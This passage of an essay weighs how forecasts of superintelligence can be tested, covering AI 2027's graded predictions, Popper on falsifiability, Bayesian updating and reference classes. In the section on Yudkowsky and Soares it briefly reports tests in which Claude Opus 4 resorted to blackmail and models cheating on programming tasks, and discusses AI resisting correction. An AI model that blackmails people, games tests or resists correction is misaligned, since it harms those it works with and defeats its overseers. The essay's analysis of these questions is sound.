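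Kokotajlo's later scenario, AI 2027, was less accurate in its first year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, against a forecast of 85 per cent. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than forecast, but its revenue of roughly $20 billion exceeded the forecast of $18 billion.

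The group graded its own predictions, and the overall result depends on the averaging method. When each prediction is counted separately, the mean rate of progress was 75 per cent of the predicted pace and the median was 84 per cent. Progress on time horizons was 104 per cent of the pace in one version of the forecast and 66 per cent in another. There are two versions because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The group deserves credit for reporting the lower overall figure.

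Nine months later, the scenario looked more accurate on one important measure. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated the speed-up at Anthropic to be 1.7-fold, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be 40 hours or less. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, and she had added a little in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast was clearly too low. She now guessed that the year-end figure would be more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

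She had also given AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance of doing each of five harder ones. She reviewed these predictions in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Of the likelier five, AI had finished a Pokémon game and scored full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, and had probably produced a simple visual novel. She could not tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, and a coherent four-minute film seemed close. Of the harder five, only a publishable mathematics paper was arguably within reach. Agents could not plan a wedding for a hundred guests, make a film of festival quality, write an excellent text adventure or match a top player at a new card game.

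Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, although the number of successes was close to what she expected. Her probabilities implied that AI would succeed at four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August she counted about three successes among the easier tasks and perhaps one among the harder ones. She adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

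Her predictions are not always too low, either. In the survey for 2025, where she finished third of the 421, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue by almost half.

### Forecasts that came too early

AI has often changed work more slowly than forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport writes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this hope was disappointed and that he will stop reacting to such predictions.

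Predictions of very capable AI by 2025 failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which it rates mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than nine months after the deadline.

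Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* gives $60 billion as the best figure for actual revenue and calls this forecast his clearest miss. If that revenue kept growing as fast as the three laboratories' combined revenue did in 2025, it would reach $100 billion about four months later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) instead picks his prediction that openly available models would fade as the clearest miss, and finds three of his eight main predictions on track.

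Economic forecasts have therefore been wrong in both directions. Some people expected AI to replace workers quickly and were wrong, but the 421 forecasters, though unusually optimistic about AI, expected only about half the revenue that its developers earned. Both errors were possible because companies can buy a lot of AI without dismissing the staff who use it.

### What a good record is worth

Someone who has predicted AI well for three years has shown that she understands how current methods improve, but she may still be wrong about superintelligence, because people who disagree about superintelligence can make the same short-term forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for AGI were far apart largely because they disagreed about how much benchmarks mean. If both predict the same benchmark score for next year, the actual score cannot help decide between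 their AGI dates.

In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about the risk from AI by 2100. That result gives no reason to trust either the pessimists or the optimists more about the long-term risk.

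Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his success should raise her confidence in AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He noted that AI 2027 covers fewer years than the earlier story but more changes in the technology, including AI systems that take over AI research. His record is good evidence about the kind of change he has already predicted, from chatbots to agents, but much weaker evidence about a machine unlike any that people have built.

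Simon's failure is also weak evidence against present forecasters. He had a few small programs and no series of measurements, while Cotra and Lifland can check their expectations every few months. But data does not guarantee a good forecast. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal output, applied the same law to human thought, and came to expect near-infinite acceleration by 2025. A forecaster who infers superintelligence from benchmark scores similarly extrapolates beyond what she has measured.

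Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from hard work and money, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which they cannot. Their example of the unpredictable kind was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. They said the problem's age suggested it was probably not about to be solved, and Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later. The recent record gives some support to forecasts of superintelligence if it needs only more computing and more training, but very little if it needs an unknown idea, which could come early or late.

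### The predictions people remember

People mostly quote predictions that turned out strikingly right or wrong. Simon's 1965 prediction appears in many histories of AI, but those of his more cautious colleagues rarely do. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed several dozen computer scientists, and most of them correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by about 2014. Armstrong counted a survey as one prediction, so all their answers together had the same weight in his data as one enthusiast's prediction.

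AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons why the dates in published AI predictions tend to be too early. Optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The average of published dates is therefore likely to be somewhat too early, even if every forecaster is sincere.

The same problem affects Kokotajlo's reputation. If 200 people had written detailed scenarios in 2021, and each had a 1 per cent chance of looking this good by luck, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them would, and journalists would interview that person. But very few people wrote anything so detailed, which makes luck a less likely explanation for Kokotajlo's success, though he says he was lucky to get the exact years right.

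Readers can avoid this selection by deciding which forecasts to score before they know the results. The tournament questions, AI 2027 and Cotra's ten tasks meet that condition. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) also meets it, with a sceptical forecast that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

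## Why the claim is hard to confirm or refute

Anyone can check a forecast about AI in 2027 once the year is over. The claim that somebody will one day build a superintelligence has no deadline. Although building one would confirm the claim, a thousand years without one would not refute it, because somebody might still succeed the year after. Conversely, a single superintelligence would refute the claim that nobody will ever build one, but no amount of waiting could prove it.

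This asymmetry comes from the logical form of the two claims. If B(t) means that a superintelligence exists at time t, an advocate and a firm sceptic respectively assert

∃t B(t)  and  ∀t ¬B(t)

or, in words, that B is true at some time and that it is true at none. The philosopher Karl Popper made much of this difference. He held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, which means that some possible observation would count as showing it false. Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of his book on scientific discovery, pointed out that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. One black swan refutes it. Claims that something exists are the reverse, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses unicorns as its example. Somebody who fails to find a unicorn in one place has not shown that there are none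 elsewhere.

Pelle's *Karl Popper* (2019), a forum discussion, reproduces Popper's own example, the theory that some sequence of Latin verses makes the Devil appear if a person pronounces it in the right way at the right time and place. Popper believed the theory was false, but said that no observation could establish this because there are always more verses to try. He therefore classed it as metaphysics, which left him free to reject it on other grounds.

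An existence claim can also fail because a well-tested law forbids the thing in question. Physicists reject perpetual-motion machines because they would violate the conservation of energy, not merely because nobody has built one. A sceptic could likewise refute the reachability claim by finding a law that rules out building a superintelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues attempted something close to this with their intractability theorem, but the theorem does not cover human behaviour in particular. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to sceptics who infer from the swan example that advocates carry the whole burden of proof.

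Confirming the claim may also be harder than the logic suggests. Musk has already announced that superintelligence is here, on evidence that falls far short of Bostrom's definition. Confirming that a machine far exceeds the best people in nearly every field would require comparing them in fields such as diplomacy, where experts disagree about what good work is and results take years to appear.

Adding a date makes the claim testable, but if nobody builds a superintelligence, the claim cannot be refuted until that date. Good's 1965 forecast took 35 years to fail. A government deciding now whether to prepare for a superintelligence in 2045 cannot wait for the result.

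### What fifty empty years would show

Each year that passes without a superintelligence is still some evidence against the claim that people can build one. Suppose that at the start of 2001 a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance that people could build a superintelligence within the century. She also assumed that if they could, they would, and that each of the hundred years was equally likely to be the one. Her beliefs are like a box of 200 tickets, with 100 blank and 100 each naming a different year. If nobody has built a superintelligence by the end of 2050, she throws away the 50 tickets for the years that have passed. Of the 150 left, 50 name a year, so her credence that people could build one within the century has fallen from one half to one third.

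In general, if her credence starts at p and a fraction f of the period passes without a superintelligence, it becomes

p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

The table applies this formula to her and to two people who started with firmer opinions.

| Empty years | Started at 50% | Started at 95% | Started at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43% | 93% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 33% | 90% | 2.6% |
| 75 | 20% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 90 | 9% | 66% | 0.5% |
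| 99 | 1% | 16% | 0.05% |

After fifty years, the confident advocate still gives the claim a probability of 90 per cent, while the confident sceptic gives it less than 3 per cent. They disagree this much even though both revised their credences by the same rule in response to the same evidence, and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

The longer the forecaster waits without seeing superintelligence, the higher the chance she gives it of arriving in the coming year. She put that chance at one in 200 in 2001 and puts it at one in 150 in 2051, because fewer tickets remain and each is a larger share of the total. An advocate can therefore consistently think that superintelligence has become less likely overall but more likely to arrive within the next year.

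How much a forecaster learns from waiting depends on when she expects superintelligence to arrive. Suppose she gives it a 50 per cent chance of ever arriving. If she assigns 80 per cent of that probability to the next fifty years and they pass without it, her estimate should fall to one in six. If she spreads the probability evenly over a thousand years, the same fifty years should lower her estimate only to 49 per cent. A prediction that superintelligence will arrive "some day" has no time limit, so waiting hardly changes its probability.

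### Definitions that move

Even a prediction with a date is hard to judge if people disagree about what would fulfil it. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, complains that nobody has given clear criteria for recognising runaway AI, so nobody can ever declare a prediction of it wrong. The software developer Maciej Ceglowski similarly said in his 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" that "general intelligence" could mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI or fluency in language, depending on who was using the term.

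deBoer overstates his case. A word with blurred edges can still have clear applications, and nobody needed an exact definition of ultraintelligence to see that no machine of the year 2000 came near it. His complaint is fair when a forecast is so loose that supporters could call almost any outcome a success.

Definitions cause more trouble when people change them after seeing a result. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, when Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he concluded that chess did not require thought. A sceptic who reasons this way each time a machine passes a test will never accept a result as evidence of general intelligence.

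Conversely, advocates can lower the standard. Zuckerberg and the American government now use the word in looser senses, so someone who forecast superintelligence by 2026 could claim to have been right even if no machine had met the definition that made the forecast interesting.

Changing the standard can be a reasonable response to evidence rather than an evasion. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Hofstadter had learned that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. But a person who drops a test should also become less confident in the theory that led her to choose it. This is easier to check if she names her next test before any machine has taken it.

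### Many routes and many obstacles

The claim is hard to refute because it does not depend on any one method. If language models stopped improving, an advocate could still argue that brain emulation or artificial evolution might produce superintelligence.

The failure of one route to superintelligence should lower an advocate's confidence that it will be achieved, even if others remain open. Suppose three independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If one fails, the chance falls to 51 per cent. It would fall further if the routes shared a difficulty, because the failure of one would then be evidence against the rest. If an advocate's confidence stays the same as routes fail, it was not based on those routes.

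Sceptics can likewise cite many obstacles, so overcoming one still leaves others to answer. Ceglowski's talk gives eleven separate arguments against the idea of a dangerous superintelligence, ranging from the slowness of childhood to the Australian army's failure to defeat a population of emus. An advocate who answered one would still face ten. Even so, each obstacle overcome should raise the estimated chance of superintelligence. If there are three independent obstacles and an even chance of overcoming each, the overall chance is one in eight. Once engineers have overcome one, it rises to one in four.

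An argument is harder to test when it begins with an event that has not happened yet. In comments on his blog in 2017, Häggström defended the idea of self-improving AI against the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi, who said it showed no understanding of the state of AI at the time. Häggström answered that the idea concerned what might follow a future breakthrough, perhaps a distant one. Another commenter replied that, in that case, recent progress in AI was irrelevant to the idea.

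The commenter had found a real weakness. If the argument is only about what happens after the breakthrough, the failings and successes of present machines are not evidence either way. But this weakness was partly temporary. By November 2026 METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so people could start to test one part of the argument.

### "Clever enough" and "not really intelligent"

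An advocate can answer the objection that experiments take time by saying that a superintelligence would need fewer of them, and the objection that it would have no hands by saying that it would persuade people to do physical work for it. Ceglowski parodies such replies when he writes that "any superintelligence worth its salt" could make tiny machines that do all sorts of things.

Some of these replies are reasonable. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would plan experiments far better than the best scientists do, so an objection fails if it assumes ordinary planning. But if an advocate answers every objection this way, "superintelligence" just means whatever would overcome the objection. One can ask the advocate which problems intelligence would not solve. There should be some, since no mind can get more energy out of a battery than the battery holds.

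The reply also fails to answer doubts about whether people can build a superintelligence, because the machine cannot help its builders before it exists. Advocates of recursive self-improvement partly avoid this difficulty, since they expect weaker AI to do the building. But they then need evidence that AI at each stage is good enough to produce the next, and the final machine's intelligence is not evidence of that.

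Some sceptical arguments are likewise compatible with any result. Ceglowski observes that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier. He also suggests that a mind much smarter than ours might be crippled by despair. Both are possible, but a sceptic could use either to dismiss any increase in machines' abilities, and nobody can now test whether very intelligent machines despair.

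Scepticism is even harder to refute when any machine ability can be dismissed as "not real intelligence". Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist, argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" that people own and control AI like any other technology. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, an investor's reply, objects that his claim that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive" packs several doubtful assumptions into one sentence. If being alive means being a biological organism, no computer is alive, and by Andreessen's reasoning no behaviour could count as evidence that an AI had goals. But a chess program can find the moves that beat its opponent without being alive.

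Searle's view that machines only imitate thought is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether a machine will outperform people.

Ceglowski also offers a reason not to weigh the arguments. He imagines visitors in strange robes who persuade their host within an hour that a UFO is coming. Even if the host can find no flaw in their case, their robes and remote compound are reasons to distrust it. This is sound advice for someone who is easily talked into things, as Ceglowski says he is, but it protects a belief from good arguments as well as bad ones. A sceptic on Häggström's blog, for example, said that no argument could change his mind without new evidence.

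### Predicting an idea that nobody has had

Another of Popper's arguments, if correct, raises a problem for predictions of superintelligence even before they specify a date. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict history from scientific laws. He argued that what people know strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* explains the second premise by pointing out that anyone who could predict a future piece of knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge.

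Predicting an invention can require describing it in enough detail that the prediction is itself the invention. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in 1981 with a story about a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and realises that he has just invented it himself. If building a superintelligence requires an idea that nobody has had, it seems that forecasters cannot predict it either.

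A Mises Wire article argues that Popper's argument only looks like a proof. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people do not have now, so it is trivially true that they do not have it now. A professor might tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. This criticism undermines Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic alone, though the article accepts that later generations will probably know a great deal that nobody foresees today.

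A better reply to MacIntyre is that people can predict what a machine will do without knowing its design. The man in the story invented the wheel because he described how it is put together. He could have correctly predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find a way to move heavy loads without dragging them within ten years. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century, although they could not have built a set. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published targets for its chips up to fifteen years ahead and marked in red those for which nobody yet had a manufacturing method. Engineers later met many of these.

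Bostrom's definition describes what a superintelligence would do without specifying its design, so the wheel story does not rule out predicting one. But describing what a machine would do gives no reason to think that any machine can do it, since people can describe a perpetual-motion machine just as clearly. The chip makers had decades of steady progress to support their targets, and forecasters of superintelligence need the same kind of support from outside the definition.

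Popper's argument is more convincing about the effects of a superintelligence than about whether somebody will build one. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes the point that the ancient Romans, who had no concept of an electronic computer, could not have predicted its effects on our economy. If a superintelligence made discoveries that depended on concepts nobody has yet, forecasters today could not predict the effects of those discoveries either, though they could still be right that somebody would build a superintelligence.

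### The charge that the belief is unfalsifiable

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen asked those who fear that AI will kill everyone: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He thought their only answer was that nobody could prove it wouldn't happen. Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that he wrote the essay to get people to stop "freaking out" about AI.

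*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) develops the charge in detail. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues want this theory to predict something about the weaker systems that exist now, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, they argue, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" and closer to theology than to science.

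Yudkowsky and Soares consider a model's friendliness weak evidence of what it would do with more power, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues' main objection is that one could say the same of anybody. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

Andreessen, like Barnett and colleagues, criticizes the claim that a superintelligence would be deadly, not the claim that somebody will build one. The two claims differ in logical form. The book's title, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies," is a universal statement, like the one about swans. A single harmless superintelligence would refute it, so it is falsifiable by Popper's standard. But nobody can run the test yet, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive to record the result. Barnett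 and colleagues seem to have this practical difficulty in mind when they use the word "functionally."

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from present systems, such as tests in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and cases of models cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are typically human, so these cases fit a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives. They also argue that millions of ordinary conversations with hardly any sign of plotting count against the book. These may be good objections, but if the evidence favours a rival theory, the book's theory is not wholly unfalsifiable.

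The charge fits better as a criticism of how people defend a theory. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would make today's language models behave helpfully, and later maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. Popper similarly accused later Marxists of reinterpreting Marx's theory to save it after some of its testable predictions had failed. Whether this describes Yudkowsky and Soares fairly depends on what they wrote before language models, and Barnett and colleagues assert the pattern without documenting it.

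Barnett and colleagues also have to extrapolate. They expect developers to make AI safe by releasing it, finding faults and correcting them, and they point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But none of those models could have resisted correction, and nobody can yet test whether the method would work on a superintelligence.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

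The best answer to the charge is that a claim need not be provable or refutable today for evidence to bear on it. Evidence E changes the odds of a hypothesis H by a factor that depends on how strongly each side would have expected it:

new odds = old odds × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2040 gives it odds of one to nine. She might read METR's assessment of Anthropic and judge the speed-up it describes to be three times as likely if superintelligence will arrive by then as if it won't. Her odds would become one to three, raising her estimate to 25 per cent. If AI's help with research then stopped growing for two years, and she thought this half as likely if superintelligence was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't, her estimate would fall to 14 per cent. Both observations would inform her estimate, but neither would settle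 the question. These likelihoods are also her own judgements, and another reader of the same assessment might think the speed-up about equally likely either way.

The same mathematics exposes a belief that its holder has protected from evidence. A person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might hold after looking, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

P(H) = P(H if E) · P(E) + P(H if not E) · P(not E)

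If one test result would raise a person's credence in a claim, the opposite result must lower it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI systems develop alien motives, and a 20 per cent chance that a certain test will reveal blackmail. If finding blackmail would raise the first figure to 60 per cent, finding none must lower it to 47.5 per cent. Likewise, if Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail as evidence for their view, they must count good behaviour as evidence against it, though perhaps only weak evidence. A sceptic who cites each failure of a machine as a sign that machines will never think must also become less confident whenever one succeeds.

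Popper would not have accepted this answer. He denied that evidence makes theories probable, because any rule for assigning the probabilities would need a justification, which would need another, and so on without end. He also argued that in a large enough universe almost any existence claim is very probable, including the one about the Latin verses in his Devil example. A long enough future has a similar effect, since it gives people more chances to do anything they are able to do. A high credence that somebody will build a superintelligence "some day" may therefore reflect little more than the length of the future.

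Forecasters can hardly avoid using probabilities, however philosophers interpret them. If a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, one dry day does not prove her wrong, but a thousand such forecasts can show whether it rains about 70 per cent of the time. The first superintelligence can arrive only once, so the probability assigned to its arrival can never be checked this way, although shorter-term forecasts of the developments leading up to it can.

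Present facts may also change few minds, because the two sides already agree on many of them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about the risks of AI. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about human extinction and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the state of the technology but not about how fast it would advance or whether people could recover from a failure.

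The podcast's guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the study concerns the danger of superintelligence more than its arrival. If the pattern holds for arrival too, testing the causes the two sides dispute will do more to bring them together than another impressive result from a machine. Researchers could check, for instance, whether AI keeps speeding up AI research when the supply of chips stops growing, long before any predicted date for superintelligence.

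## Who has to prove what

Who carries the burden of proof does not affect how likely superintelligence is. Sceptics often say that its advocates carry the burden, so anyone they have not convinced may assume that it isn't coming. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. That rule decides who should suffer from a mistake, but it does not make the defendant more likely to be innocent.

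### Extraordinary claims

Williams considers it a basic principle of rationality that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He applies this principle to the prediction that AI will bring the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Thorstad relies on the same principle when he demands unusually strong evidence of explosive growth, and he adds that a few suggestive considerations would not be enough.

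Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, so the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from the formula for updating odds. To reach even odds, someone who starts at a probability of one in a thousand needs evidence about a thousand times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while someone who starts at one in ten needs evidence only nine times as likely.

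Evidence of that strength can look ordinary. A given set of six numbers has about a one in 14 million chance of winning a lottery with 49 balls, yet people believe the newspaper that prints the winning numbers, because it would hardly ever print exactly those numbers by mistake. Weaker evidence also accumulates. Three independent findings, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, are together a thousand times as likely if it is true.

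The rule counts more heavily against some claims about superintelligence than others. Thorstad applies it to the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice, while Williams applies it to a claim that includes a date only a few years away. Both claims could deserve a low prior even if people will probably build a superintelligence slowly over the next two centuries. Williams admits that he knows of no knockdown argument for scepticism, so sceptics have to allow that the advocates might be right.

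### Neither side wins by default

Häggström's dispute with Dubhashi began in May 2016, when Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, gave a seminar criticising his book *Here Be Dragons* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As Häggström tells it, all three accepted the possibility claim and disagreed about whether people could reach superintelligence this century. He wrote the two positions as competing hypotheses:

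- Superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not reach it by 2100 except perhaps by extreme luck.
- Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can reach it by 2100 if nothing holds progress back.

Häggström says Dubhashi and Lappin treat superintelligence as hard to build until somebody builds it, and dismiss all evidence to the contrary as "mere logical possibility". For example, they set aside Kurzweil's proposal for brain emulation after mentioning one possible complication.

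Häggström replied by imagining an equally stubborn opponent who takes superintelligence to be within reach until somebody proves that there is an obstacle, such as a theorem that only blind search through an astronomical number of designs could find a superintelligent one. This opponent could dismiss every sceptical argument as showing the "mere logical possibility" that the task is hard. Both hypotheses are claims about how hard superintelligence is to design, so anyone who asserts either of them needs evidence.

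Having no reason to favour either hypothesis does not make the two equally likely. Someone who gave superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 on that basis alone would, by the same reasoning, give it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, which leaves no chance of its arriving between 2050 and 2100.

### Where a prior comes from

Forecasters usually get a prior by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and counting how often the outcome occurred. Several classes may seem to fit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had left before, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency,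 and each class might give a different frequency.

Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so a forecaster who wants to count cases has only failures to count. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such problems in the eighteenth century. If every rate of success seems equally likely beforehand, and *n* tries have all failed, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* tries is

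*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The result depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as a try.

| What counts as one try | Failures so far | Tries left before 2101 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 74 | 0.7% |
| A year since the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 74 | 51% |
| A fixed amount of AI research, if people do ten times as much by 2100 as they have done so far | 70 | 700 | 91% |

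Every row uses the fact that nobody has built a superintelligence yet. People who see superintelligence as an upheaval in human history will find the years since farming began a natural reference class, while those who see it as an engineering goal will prefer to count years or amounts of research. So a person who calls the claim extraordinary has usually chosen a reference class already, perhaps without noticing.

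None of these figures is a good forecast. For almost all of the 10,000 years, nobody was trying to build a thinking machine, so the lack of one shows little about what people can achieve when they try. Laplace's rule also overestimates the chances of new projects, since it gives any project an even chance of succeeding in its first year. The table is more useful for showing how much evidence a person needs from each starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.7 per cent needs evidence that favours superintelligence by about 135 to one to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 51 per cent needs none. A forecaster can avoid depending on one reference class by starting from several and checking whether her conclusion holds for all of them.

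### "If" and "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described another way people avoid having to prove something. He criticised writers on the ethics of nanotechnology who assumed some remote invention for argument's sake and then derived a consequence that needed attention now. By the end of the argument they had dropped the "if", and the invention sounded inevitable.

One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. If people ever learned to stop it, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He calls this a "perfectly legitimate conditional". The mistake is to conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

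In terms of probability, the mistake is to leave out a factor:

P(human-level AI, then superintelligence) = P(human-level AI) × P(superintelligence if human-level AI)

A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance by 2040, and superintelligence a 90 per cent chance of following within a year, should give the whole sequence an 18 per cent chance. If she spends a book defending the 90 per cent, readers may remember only that figure. Readers can misread Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in the same way, because it assumes a machine that already surpasses everyone. Thorstad granted near-human AI for the sake of argument, to test what would follow, so an advocate could not cite him as evidence that such AI is coming.

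Nordmann also distrusted arguments that begin "if present trends continue". In 2002 patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain–computer interface, and four years later they could send 40. According to the minutes of one workshop, the interfaces might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann denied that any trend led from spelling out letters to communicating thoughts. The projected date was too early, but in 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. Nordmann could reply that these implants detect attempts to move the mouth rather than thoughts. Still, the workshop's guess was closer to what happened than his criticism suggested.

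Nordmann thought people had reasoned better about global warming. They checked that the trend was real and asked what might slow it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water. Bostrom had written that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann accused him of inferring equal probabilities from a lack of certainty, and compared this reasoning to that of creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is too harsh, because Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines by 2050. But Nordmann is right that anyone who wants the public to give its limited attention to a possible future should provide evidence for it.

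A conditional argument is legitimate as long as its conclusion keeps the "if". It can show what follows from an assumption, as Thorstad's does. It can also justify preparing when that would take longer than the likely warning time. A town can plan for a flood without predicting one, but it should estimate the chance of one before deciding how much to spend.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

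People who think superintelligence is almost impossible or almost certain also have to allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to do this. If X is the event and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated P(X|A).

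Suppose her figure is one in a million. Her argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and if it is, the event has one chance in ten of happening. The overall probability is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times her figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a new calculation that lowered her figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference if it were just as likely to contain a mistake. Asking somebody else to check the argument could make a large difference.

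One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of serious error. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. The error may be in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones. It may be in the model, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored the contribution of lithium-7 and got an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Or the theory may be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

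Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons at CERN. Some people feared that a particle collider might create a black hole, or a lump of "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays constantly cause more violent collisions without destroying the Moon or stars. They used this argument to put the risk from strange matter at an earlier American collider below two in a billion per year of operation.

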